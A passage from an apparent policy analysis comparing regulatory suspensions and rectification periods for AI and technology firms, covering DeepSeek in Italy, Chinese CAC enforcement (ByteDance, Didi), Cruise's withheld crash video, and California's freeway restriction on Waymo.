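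V may explain only part of DeepSeek's behaviour. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025) reports the head of the Korean commission as saying that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important, while the company told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy. DeepSeek's consumer service is also free, so it loses no subscription income when users leave. Yet a few months later it hired lawyers and wrote an Italian version of its terms to satisfy the AGCM, which suggests that it had some interest in Italy.

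The burden of each authority's demands explains more. The AGCM asked for warnings, a translation and a promise of further research. The Korean commission let DeepSeek keep sending data abroad if it informed users and let them refuse. The Garante treated storage in China as a violation in itself, so DeepSeek might have had to move Italians' data to servers elsewhere to comply.

The Garante's speed may also have mattered. In late January DeepSeek was coping with a sudden rush of users and with cyberattacks that limited registrations, and it had no Italian lawyers that the Garante knew of. If the Garante had pressed its questions for the full 20 days, it might have received better answers. But DeepSeek has had Italian lawyers since at least September 2025, and nothing in the Garante's account of 2025 suggests that the company asked it to lift the ban.

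If parliament gave the Garante the power to order blocks, e would rise towards one, except for users with a VPN. Such a law would change the conduct of companies that can now ignore a partial ban but would not want to lose the whole market. DeepSeek may be one of them. A block would almost certainly not change Clothoff's conduct, only exclude it more completely from the market.

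## China: rectification periods, app removals and the Didi case

The Garante could order DeepSeek and Clothoff to stop processing Italians' data, but it could not make internet providers enforce the orders. Chinese regulators have far more control over companies in their own country. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its provincial and city offices can have an app removed from domestic app stores within days and summon its managers. Companies know this, so officials can often start with a meeting and a deadline.

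### What the law provides

China's rules for chatbots, image generators and other generative AI took effect in August 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide none, regulators warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service. An earlier draft also allowed fines and permanent closure. The accounting firm PwC's commentary *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the deletion of both as a preference for guiding companies to correct faults first.

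The 2016 Cybersecurity Law is the most important of the older laws. It covers anyone who runs a service over a network. Legislators first amended it in October 2025, and the new version, with higher fines, has applied since 1 January 2026 (the Library of Congress's *China* (2026)). The table shows the steps for a company that fails to stop or report banned content, using the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

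| Step | When it applies | What regulators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | They find a fairly serious security risk, or an incident has happened | Question the head of the company, which must then remove the risk |
| First penalty | The company failed to stop or report banned content | Order it to rectify, warn it and criticise it publicly; they may add a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Second penalty | The company refuses to rectify, or the circumstances are serious | Fine it 500,000 to 2 million yuan; they may also suspend its business, close the website or app, or revoke its licence |
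| Third penalty | The consequences are exceptionally severe | Fine it 2 million to 10 million yuan and also suspend, close or revoke |

The managers responsible also pay fines, of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) at the top step.

A company faces the second penalty if it refuses to correct the fault or if officials consider the case serious. Refusal is easy to establish, but the law doesn't define "serious", so officials can choose whether to apply the penalties in steps or skip the correction deadline.

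The law also limits app closures to certain violations, such as letting users sign up without proving their identity or leaving banned content online. A company that neglects its network security faces only fines under this law, even after a large data leak, although the separate Personal Information Protection Law allows regulators to suspend apps that misuse personal data.

The newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that when regulators give a company a deadline to correct a fault, they can also require it to stop registering new users. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop providing the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.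 The fine rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

These fines are too small to deter a successful company. The firm in the first section, with revenue of €30,000 a day, would earn back the 100,000 yuan in about half a day. Any deterrence has to come from the pause on new users and the order to stop.

App stores enforce many of these rules. Before listing a companion app, a store must check that the developer has assessed the app's safety and filed the necessary documents. It must also warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a store that knowingly carries an app with banned content faces the same penalties as the companies in the table. A store can therefore remove an app to protect itself, even if no regulator has issued an order against the developer.

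### Filing before launch

Many AI services break the rules from their first day because they launch without filing. Article 17 of the 2023 rules requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, lawyers advise anyone offering a chatbot to the general public to file.

According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a company must file its recommendation and search algorithms with the national CAC and its generative AI with the provincial office. It must disclose how it manages risks, protects data, tests accuracy and moderates content, among other things. A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

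By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its regular public notice on filings. Every live application must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number. A missing filing is therefore one of the easiest faults to detect, because an app store employee can spot it without testing the product. Huawei added a special check for filings to its app store in the first half of 2026.

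Filing also means that a Chinese regulator considering a suspension already has the company's own description of its system and can compare it with what went wrong. The Garante, by contrast, had to ask OpenAI how ChatGPT worked after switching it off in 2023.

Filing delays a product's launch. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that Beijing had shortened the average filing time to two months by February 2026, partly by guiding companies individually. That is still long for a start-up, since the company in the first section would last only 57 days without revenue, even with lower computing bills. A sensible company files while still developing the product, but one short of cash has an obvious reason to launch first and file later.

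Large companies also have to wait. Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but the features appeared on the CAC's list of filed services only on 15 July 2026 (Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026)). It is unclear how much of that time Apple spent on the filing, since it also had to find a Chinese model to build on. For users in China, the delay had a similar effect to a suspension that began before the launch.

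### Two provinces, two outcomes

In the second quarter of 2025, regulators in Guangdong province summoned 87 online platforms for talks, issued 19 warnings and fined 12 operators. They also removed 42 apps from stores and closed 27 illegal websites with the help of the provincial communications authority (MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025)). These figures cover all kinds of online services, not only AI.

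Guangdong's figures only partly fit the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described. Officials held many talks, but they removed or closed 69 apps and websites and fined only 12 operators. This is probably partly because illegal websites often have no identifiable owner to fine or persuade. Asking a store to remove an app also takes much less work than proving a violation and calculating a fine.

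One of the removed apps used AI to generate audio and text, some of it vulgar and indecent. Officials inspected the company's premises and found that its content review system was inadequate. The company also had no cybersecurity management system and no emergency plan, which broke the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI rules. The regulator gave the operator only a warning, which belongs to the lowest penalty step, but also removed the app from the stores. Officials had evidently decided that the content was too harmful to leave up while the company fixed its systems, or that a company with such weak content review could not fix them quickly.

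In early 2026, the regulator in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, found that a company was running a generative AI application without having registered it or put it through the required safety evaluation. The regulator considered this a cybersecurity risk but chose the gentler response of summoning the company (MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026)). Under the rules, the company had to evaluate the application, submit the paperwork to the local office and display its registration number, and it risked suspension if it refused.

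A rectification period suits a missing registration well because the fault is certain, the company knows exactly how to correct it, and an official can verify the correction by checking a list. None of this was true of the Guangdong app, since a list can't confirm that a content filter works. But the Wuxi regulator could learn whether the application was safe only from the evaluation the company had skipped, so users carried the risk if the service stayed open in the meantime.

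Regulators can also combine the lower steps. Shortly before the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect, officials in Beijing found that an app was recording which other apps people installed and deleted, even while they weren't using it. It also required unnecessary access to their files when they uploaded AI portraits. In a single decision, the regulator ordered the company to correct these practices, warned it and fined it (Jin 2026, in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*).

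### What the campaign figures count

Chinese regulators do much of their work in campaigns lasting a few months, in which offices across the country pursue the same list of violations. The CAC began one against the misuse of AI in April 2025 and another at the end of April 2026. CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the second would last four months. The published totals are large, but they count very different things.

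| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3,500 AI products | April to June 2025, nationwide | Products "dealt with", including web applications, AI agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one |
| About 2,700 AI agents | Late April to June 2025, Shanghai | Agents taken down |
| Over 14,000 AI products | April to early July 2026, nationwide | Websites, apps and agents "dealt with" |
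| Over 1,300 AI goods | April to early July 2026, nationwide | Goods taken off sale |

The 2025 national figure comes from Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, and the Shanghai figure from the news site TechNode. If the national total included Shanghai's 2,700 agents, they made up about three-quarters of it. Users can often create an agent on a larger platform within minutes by writing a few instructions. Shanghai penalised only three services over registration in that period.

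MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) described all 14,000 products as removed. The Chinese announcement, reprinted in Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), uses a broader word, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"), which can also cover a warning or a correction. In its national totals, the announcement uses the word for taking something off the shelves only for the 1,300 goods and for nine open-source datasets. The goods were probably shopping-site listings for face-swapping software and similar tools. It would be a mistake to add the 1,300 to the 14,000, or to treat it as the part of the 14,000 that regulators removed.

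Regulators dealt with about 14,000 products in some ten weeks, more than six times the number of services and applications that companies had lawfully filed or registered by the end of October. Most of these products can't have come from companies with an office and a staff. Most of the operators probably lost an afternoon's work when their product was removed, and they could start again under another name. Such removals prevent harm while the product is gone, but they would deter few people.

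The campaign may have had more effect on the platforms. According to the announcement, Alibaba improved its detection of illegal content, and the AI company Zhipu introduced a system for catching users who turn a harmless conversation towards a forbidden subject. Offices also opened a dedicated channel for public complaints. Technical improvements like these can outlast a campaign, although the companies reported them to a regulator that wanted to announce progress.

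### ByteDance and the question of size

On 28 April 2026, just before the second campaign began, the CAC announced measures against three products of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They were the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng, which generates images and videos. Inspectors had found that none labelled AI-generated content effectively. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to rectify the fault, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible (Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*), but the apps stayed available.

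The labelling rules, introduced in 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a visible label for audiences and hidden data that lets officials trace the source. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. A labelling fault in a popular video editor therefore probably lets far more unlabelled material into circulation than any of the small tools that lost their listings.

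It is tempting to conclude that regulators remove small products and correct big ones. The cases don't line up quite so neatly.

| Case | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Didi, 2021 | Illegal collection of personal data | Pause on new users, app removal, later a fine |
| AI app in Guangdong, 2025 | Indecent content, poor review system | App removal and a warning |
| Various mobile apps, November 2025 | AI content without proper labels | Warnings, rectification orders and some app removals |
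| AI service in Wuxi, March 2026 | No registration or safety evaluation | Summons |
| Three ByteDance products, April 2026 | AI content without proper labels | Summons, rectification order, warning, penalties for staff |

The two labelling cases make the best comparison. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), the CAC punished a group of apps in November 2025 for the same offence as ByteDance's, and some of them were removed from app stores. The type of offence alone therefore can't explain why ByteDance's apps stayed in the stores. The company's size may have helped. Removing Jianying would have inconvenienced a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the violation, so proportionality would point towards a milder measure even if officials had no wish to favour the company. But the removed apps may also have ignored an earlier warning or had no labels at all, whereas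 the CAC's complaint about ByteDance was that its labels didn't work properly.

Other cases do not fit a simple rule based on size. Wuxi's regulator summoned the maker of an unregistered service. Yin and colleagues, who advise companies on these filings, say that an unfiled service is more likely to be taken down if it has many users. Didi was the dominant company in its market when it lost its listing.

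How quickly a company can correct the fault probably explains the choice between a deadline and removal better than the company's size or the legal category of the offence. ByteDance could repair its labels in a software update, so a deadline made sense. A company that has to file a whole new model needs about two months even in Beijing, and its service is unlawful until then. Leaving the service up would amount to excusing the company from filing, and removing it affects fewer people when it is small. This would also fit the Wuxi case, if the application used a filed model and needed only a registration. The explanation would be easy to test if the CAC published user numbers and the compliance history for each app it removes.

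Two of the largest companies have gone further than a regulator asked. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, both general chatbots, let users create assistants with their own personalities. Shortly before the companion rules took effect in July 2026, both companies announced they would close the feature, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, a news digest by DeepLearning.AI. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to read their old conversations, after which it would make the data unrecoverable.

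A maximum fine of about $30,000 is too small to have worried Alibaba. The companies may have feared an order against the whole chatbot, or decided that checking every user's age was too much trouble for a minor feature. Uncertainty about the new rules probably contributed. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a legal study of the rules, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise their imprecise definitions and their failure to make clear which companies in the chain carry which duties. When a company can't tell whether a tutor with a name and a cheerful manner counts as a companion, closing the feature is the safe choice. Users lost characters they had grown attached to, much as Replika's users did, although no regulator had found a fault.

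### Didi

Didi, which runs China's largest ride-hailing service, isn't an AI company like those in the other cases, but no comparable Chinese company has been suspended for longer. It raised $4.4 billion by selling shares on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the main app for illegally collecting personal data, and within a week it had 25 more of the company's apps removed.

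The share sale evidently determined when the CAC acted. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had urged Didi weeks earlier to postpone the sale and examine its network security. Didi went ahead with the sale. The CAC published no evidence at the time of what Didi had done with people's data, and the details did not become public for more than a year.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. The regulator listed 16 violations going back to June 2015. Didi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected face recognition data on 107 million passengers and stored drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The CAC also accused the company of pretending to comply with regulators' demands while evading their supervision.

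Didi could not register new users again until 16 January 2023, 563 days after the order and 179 days after the fine. It said that it had dealt with the security problems and comprehensively rectified its practices, but it did not publicly explain what it had changed.

Didi had 377 million active users in China in the year before its share sale. After its app was removed from stores, they could keep using it, and Didi could keep collecting their data. The order protected people who had not yet joined, a small group by comparison. It was therefore a poor way to prevent the harm the CAC later described, unless Didi changed its data collection early on. The 16 findings probably came from an inspection that officials from seven government departments began at the company on 16 July 2021, which they could have carried out with the app still in the stores.

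Didi's revenue fell by 33 billion yuan, from 173.8 billion in 2021 to 140.8 billion in 2022. If Didi kept a fifth of each fare after paying its drivers, the fall cost it about 6.6 billion, somewhat less than the fine. This overstates the effect of the suspension, because pandemic lockdowns also kept many people at home in 2022. The same order would have been much more dangerous for a small company. The company in the first section would last about 90 days without new customers, and Didi's order lasted six times as long.

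Didi's rivals took advantage of the suspension. Meituan, best known for food delivery, relaunched its ride-hailing app within days, and T3 and Cao Cao each raised billions of yuan that autumn. Didi lost market share but kept its lead. Its revenue reached 192.4 billion yuan in 2023, more than before the suspension, although the end of China's pandemic restrictions also helped.

Shareholders lost the most. Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York exchange, and it did so in June 2022, when its shares were more than 80% below their offering price a year earlier. The company had been worth nearly $70 billion at the start, so shareholders lost over $50 billion, some forty times the fine. Shares in other Chinese technology companies also fell steeply in that period, so the order explains only part of the loss. In 2025 Didi agreed to pay $740 million to settle a claim by American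 investors who said it had misled them about the regulator's warnings.

On 5 July 2021 the CAC also stopped new registrations at the recruitment app Boss Zhipin and at two freight apps run by Full Truck Alliance. The companies behind these apps had recently sold shares in the United States. The apps could register users again in June 2022, and the CAC announced no fine against either company. Several other Chinese companies dropped their plans to list in New York in the summer of 2021. From February 2022, any platform holding the personal data of more than a million users had to pass a security review before listing abroad.

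The order worked as a deterrent, but mostly against selling shares abroad without the CAC's approval. It is much harder to tell whether companies also became more careful with personal data, because the CAC announced the data violations a year later and the Personal Information Protection Law had come into force in the meantime. The case also gave companies little reason to report their own violations. A company that had hidden violations for six years would have seen that Didi lost new customers on suspicion alone, and that the lesser-known companies suspended alongside it waited almost a year without a published finding.

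### Whether companies correct their faults, or hide them

Official notices describe what regulators did but rarely what happened next. Guangdong's figures don't show how many of the 87 summoned platforms changed anything or how many of the 42 removed apps came back. No Chinese or foreign study appears to have tracked AI apps after their removal. Researchers who tried would first need a list of the removed apps, and they would not have as clean a comparison as the Italian ban provided.

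The number of filings offers a little indirect evidence that the campaign pushed unfiled services to comply. Companies completed 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October 2026, or about 180 a month, compared with an average of about 57 a month since the rules took effect in August 2023. But the industry also grew very quickly over those three years and would have produced more filings anyway.

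Chinese law does encourage companies to report their own violations. The 2023 rules require a company that discovers illegal content to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, and under the Cybersecurity Law failing to report can itself lead to closure. The amended Cybersecurity Law also refers regulators to the general rules on administrative penalties, which provide for lighter treatment of a company that repairs the damage or discloses a violation the authorities did not know about. Experts interviewed by the state broadcaster said this would encourage companies to correct mistakes promptly (CCTV News (2026)).

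The companion rules are weaker on this point. Article 24 requires a company that finds a major safety risk to restrict or suspend its service and keep a record, but does not require it to inform anyone. The company must include the risk in its next safety assessment, which goes to the provincial office, but it may not owe another assessment for some time if it has already launched its companion and keeps it unchanged. The full text of the rules is in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

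In the Guangdong, Wuxi, ByteDance and Didi cases, the regulator found the fault on its own. Companies may seldom report their own faults, or the regulator may treat those that report them so mildly that their cases never appear in a public notice. These explanations have opposite implications for policy, and the published record is consistent with both.

Campaigns make matters worse by changing the risk of discovery through the year. Suppose a hidden fault has a 40% chance of discovery during a four-month campaign and 10% in the other eight months. The average is 20%, but a company's decision to report depends on the risk at the time. Under the reporting condition from the first section, with a 40% chance of suspension after a report, a company is willing to report during the campaign without any extra penalty for hiding. After the campaign, the extra penalty would have to be three times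 the cost of the suspension. Without such a penalty, a company that finds a fault after the campaign has a reason to wait. When Yang (2026) reported on the 2026 campaign in *网信部门持续开展行动整治AI应用乱象* at the start of September, the second phase was already under way and regulators' attention had moved from missing filings to fake news, impersonation and the protection of children.

### The case for rectification periods, and against

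The best argument for a rectification period is that it costs less than a suspension. In the first section's example, suspending a chatbot costs the company and its users €80,000 a day. Setting a two-week deadline instead of suspending the service for two weeks saves them €1.12 million, so the deadline is the better choice unless the fault does more than €1.12 million of damage in the meantime. The regulator doesn't have to prove its case in court first, and a company with little money can comply. Penalties on the managers responsible, as in the ByteDance case, add some deterrence without taking the service away from users.

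A deadline also gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. Yin and colleagues advise clients to keep audit reports and training records because these can reduce their liability if a regulator investigates. If officials do give credit for such records, companies benefit from testing their models thoroughly.

One objection to rectification periods is that they do little to deter first violations. A company that knows the regulator will give it a deadline before imposing a harsher penalty can ignore the rules until it is summoned. Chinese regulators limit this problem by keeping the right to skip steps, but that discretion is also the part of the system that companies and lawyers have most reason to dislike. The Guangdong app was removed immediately, while the Wuxi company received a summons, and neither could have predicted its treatment from the text of the law.

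Appeals offer limited protection. A company that receives a formal order to suspend its business can ask for a hearing and can sue. A regulatory interview isn't formally a penalty, and when an app store removes an app under its own duties, the developer may have no official decision to challenge. Suing the CAC would also mean suing the office that handles the company's next filing. Didi had leading lawyers and faced a fine of more than a billion dollars, but it accepted the decision on the day the CAC announced it.

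## Driverless cars in California: Cruise, Waymo and withheld evidence

Chinese regulators' notices list only the faults that officials found, so they can't show how often companies hide faults. A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 is much better documented. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), did not tell California's regulators that one of its cars had dragged a woman along the street. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision. Cruise and GM then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report, which includes internal messages, with one of its regulators in January 2024.

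### The collision and the night after it

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had entered the crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan sped off. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

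Cruise's staff learned of the dragging overnight. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity posted about it in an internal channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where it was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By then staff had a link to a 45-second video, with nine camera views, that showed the dragging.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the news coverage. Early reports had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise showed reporters a video that ended when its car hit the woman. Its press staff kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior members of the team knew by that morning that this was false.

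### What the officials learned

Cruise answered to three main regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses ride services, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety for the federal government. Cruise contacted all three on 3 October, along with city officials.

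| Briefing on 3 October | What the officials saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, over a poor connection | No | No copy requested |
| NHTSA | Video that cut out before the car moved again | No | Same afternoon |
| DMV | Disputed | No | 13 October |
| CPUC, by telephone | Nothing | No | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times | Yes, because officials asked | Shown at the meeting |

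Cruise planned to play the video for NHTSA and wait for questions. In a meeting to prepare, its deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the engineer who played the video had a bad internet connection at home, and when the questions didn't come, nobody from Cruise brought up the second movement.

Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting told the law firm that they had shown the whole video. DMV officials remembered a video that ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not establish which account was right. Two interviewees reported second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had missed the dragging, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet".

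Cruise also had to file written reports with NHTSA describing what happened before, during and after the crash. Its first two reports left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted them didn't know about it, but company policy required the deputy general counsel, who did, to approve the first report. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

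### Suspension first, fines later

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. In its order on the testing permit, the department wrote that the car's behaviour suggested Cruise vehicles could not respond safely when a pedestrian was underneath, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe (California DMV, 2023). In suspending the permit to carry the public, the DMV also cited a rule on misrepresenting safety information, CBS News reported.

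The California DMV's suspension of Cruise had no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). To have it lifted, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and asking for a hearing would not pause the order. Cruise could still test cars in California with a human driver ready to take over. Within days it also stopped operating driverless cars in every other state, and it then recalled all 950 of its driving systems to change the software.

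The other authorities took much longer.

| Authority | Date | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | October 2023 | Suspension with no end date | Unsafe behaviour of the car, and the omission |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False record given to NHTSA |

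The CPUC's penalty was the highest the law allowed, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise was fined the daily maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days in which it had not given the commission the full facts. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also accused Cruise of misleading the public about its contacts with regulators. The commission declined to order the independent investigation that critics wanted (SFist, 2024).

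The consent order did more to change how Cruise dealt with regulators. It required Cruise to plan improvements to its crash reporting and to meet NHTSA every quarter for two years, with an optional third year (Products Liability Law Reporter). Cruise had already amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details.

In December 2024, with Cruise's driverless permits still suspended, GM announced that it would stop funding the company's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The suspension surely contributed, since it kept Cruise off the road in San Francisco for more than a year while Waymo carried passengers there. But GM was also losing a lot of money on the business, and Cruise had chosen to stop operating in the other states. Cruise's passengers in San Francisco could switch to Waymo or a taxi, so the heaviest losses fell on GM and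 on Cruise's employees, about a quarter of whom were laid off in December 2023.

### Whether fear of suspension caused the omission

The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that the company had agreed to resolve a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

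The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators and could not reach some former employees, so its finding on intent deserves less trust than its timeline, which embarrasses its clients and rests on messages written at the time. But Cruise made its admission under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms, and a company may accept a damaging statement to avoid a trial. The charge also concerned a written report, not the meetings, where Cruise's behaviour was more confused. Cruise uploaded the video for one regulator and played it repeatedly to the city's police, which a company determined to hide the dragging would hardly have done.

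In the messages that the law firm quoted from those first days, Cruise's staff worried about headlines and about its plans to expand in San Francisco, which its leaders were due to discuss with the head of the DMV that same morning, but they did not express fear of a suspension. When a consultant warned the vice president for government affairs on 23 October that the DMV might revoke the permits, she was "so taken aback". Cruise does not seem to have expected a suspension, so the threat of one could not have made it careful or frightened it into silence.

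The reporting condition from the first section, q × S ≤ d × (S + K), leads to a similar answer. S is the cost of a suspension, and K, the extra penalty for hiding, is the total of Cruise's three money penalties, about $2.1 million. If the chance of suspension after a report (q) is 0.8 and the chance of discovery (d) is 0.2, K has to be at least three times S. The penalties would therefore be enough only if a suspension cost Cruise no more than about $704,000, or $740 for each of the 950 systems it recalled, and the permits were obviously worth far more.

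But d was much higher than 0.2. NHTSA had the full video within a day of the crash, city officials had watched the car move again, and on 6 October Forbes reported a local politician's account of the dragging. If d was 0.95, Cruise could expect to lose 0.8 × S by telling the DMV everything and at least 0.95 × S by keeping quiet, so disclosure was the better choice even without fines. Cruise probably never weighed its chances, though it may have misjudged them badly.

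The model treats a company as one person, but more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the first briefing. An employee who brings it up faces an unpleasant meeting that morning, while the consequences of silence fall on the company weeks later. Some of the people who briefed officials had not watched the video. Larger fines on the company would have done little about either problem. A rule requiring one named executive to sign each accident report and certify that it is complete might have helped, and it would have cost almost nothing.

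### Whether candour would have brought a lighter order

The DMV's first reason for the suspension was public safety. Its rules required an immediate suspension if one was needed to protect the public, and the department might have suspended Cruise even if the company had described the dragging at the start of the meeting.

The timing suggests that the car's behaviour was not the DMV's only reason for suspending the permits. The department had the full video on 13 October but waited 11 days to act, a long time if the behaviour alone was intolerable. In a tense meeting on 16 October, a DMV official said that Cruise had misled them, and a California Highway Patrol officer said that the company had a duty to tell them things they hadn't asked about. Their anger probably influenced the decision a good deal, although the department may also have needed those days to study the evidence.

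The suspension would almost certainly have been shorter if Cruise had been candid. By 2 November, nine days after the order, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still. The DMV's questions for reinstatement also covered why Cruise had not shared complete data at first and what procedures it had changed so that it would in future. A company needs more time to prove its honesty than to demonstrate a software fix on a test track. The largest penalty for the omission was therefore probably the extra length of the suspension, which no law fixed in advance.

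Cruise could have paid a larger fine, since GM owned about 79% of its parent company. The CPUC's fine was small because the legislature had capped it at $7,500 a day. A higher cap would have made fines a realistic alternative to suspension as a punishment for withholding information.

### Waymo and the freeways

Three years later the DMV issued a much narrower order against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Brian Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

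On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo must prove that its system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the DMV will lift the restriction.

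The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the DMV has no authority outside California (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The same software presumably drives its cars in all five, so a crash in a Texas work zone after a warning from California would have been very hard to defend. Waymo continued its city service and its freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

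Waymo says that its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, and 95% fewer serious crashes, than human drivers. Even if the company's own figures are right, they are averages over all its driving, and a car can be much safer than a person on ordinary streets and still be dangerous to a road crew at night. That is a good argument for restricting only freeway driving, since a full suspension would also have taken away rides that, on Waymo's figures, prevent injuries.

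Restricting one feature works only if the fault is confined to it, as this fault seems to be. The DMV had already tried a weaker measure. After similar incursions on 18 May, it imposed restrictions and required corrections. Waymo paused freeway rides that month, filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions, and resumed the rides later in the year. The November incidents showed that the repair had not worked. As with Replika's age gate in Italy, the service resumed before anyone had tested the fix enough.

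### California's new range of penalties

The DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They let the department limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in certain weather when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect at once and others in stages. Since 1 July, police have been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour before it decides on any penalty.

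The Waymo order is very likely a use of the new power, because it limits where the company can operate and does so by changing its permits. However, the department did not name the provision in its explanation to KQED.

Together these measures resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with notices and questions at the bottom, limits on operation in the middle and suspension near the top. They also reduce what a company loses by reporting a fault. If a company loses 10 units from a full suspension and 2 from a freeway ban, then with q at 0.8 and d at 0.2 the extra penalty needed to make it report falls from 30 units to 6. The lighter measures deter the fault itself less, though Waymo can still face a full suspension if it ignores the restriction.

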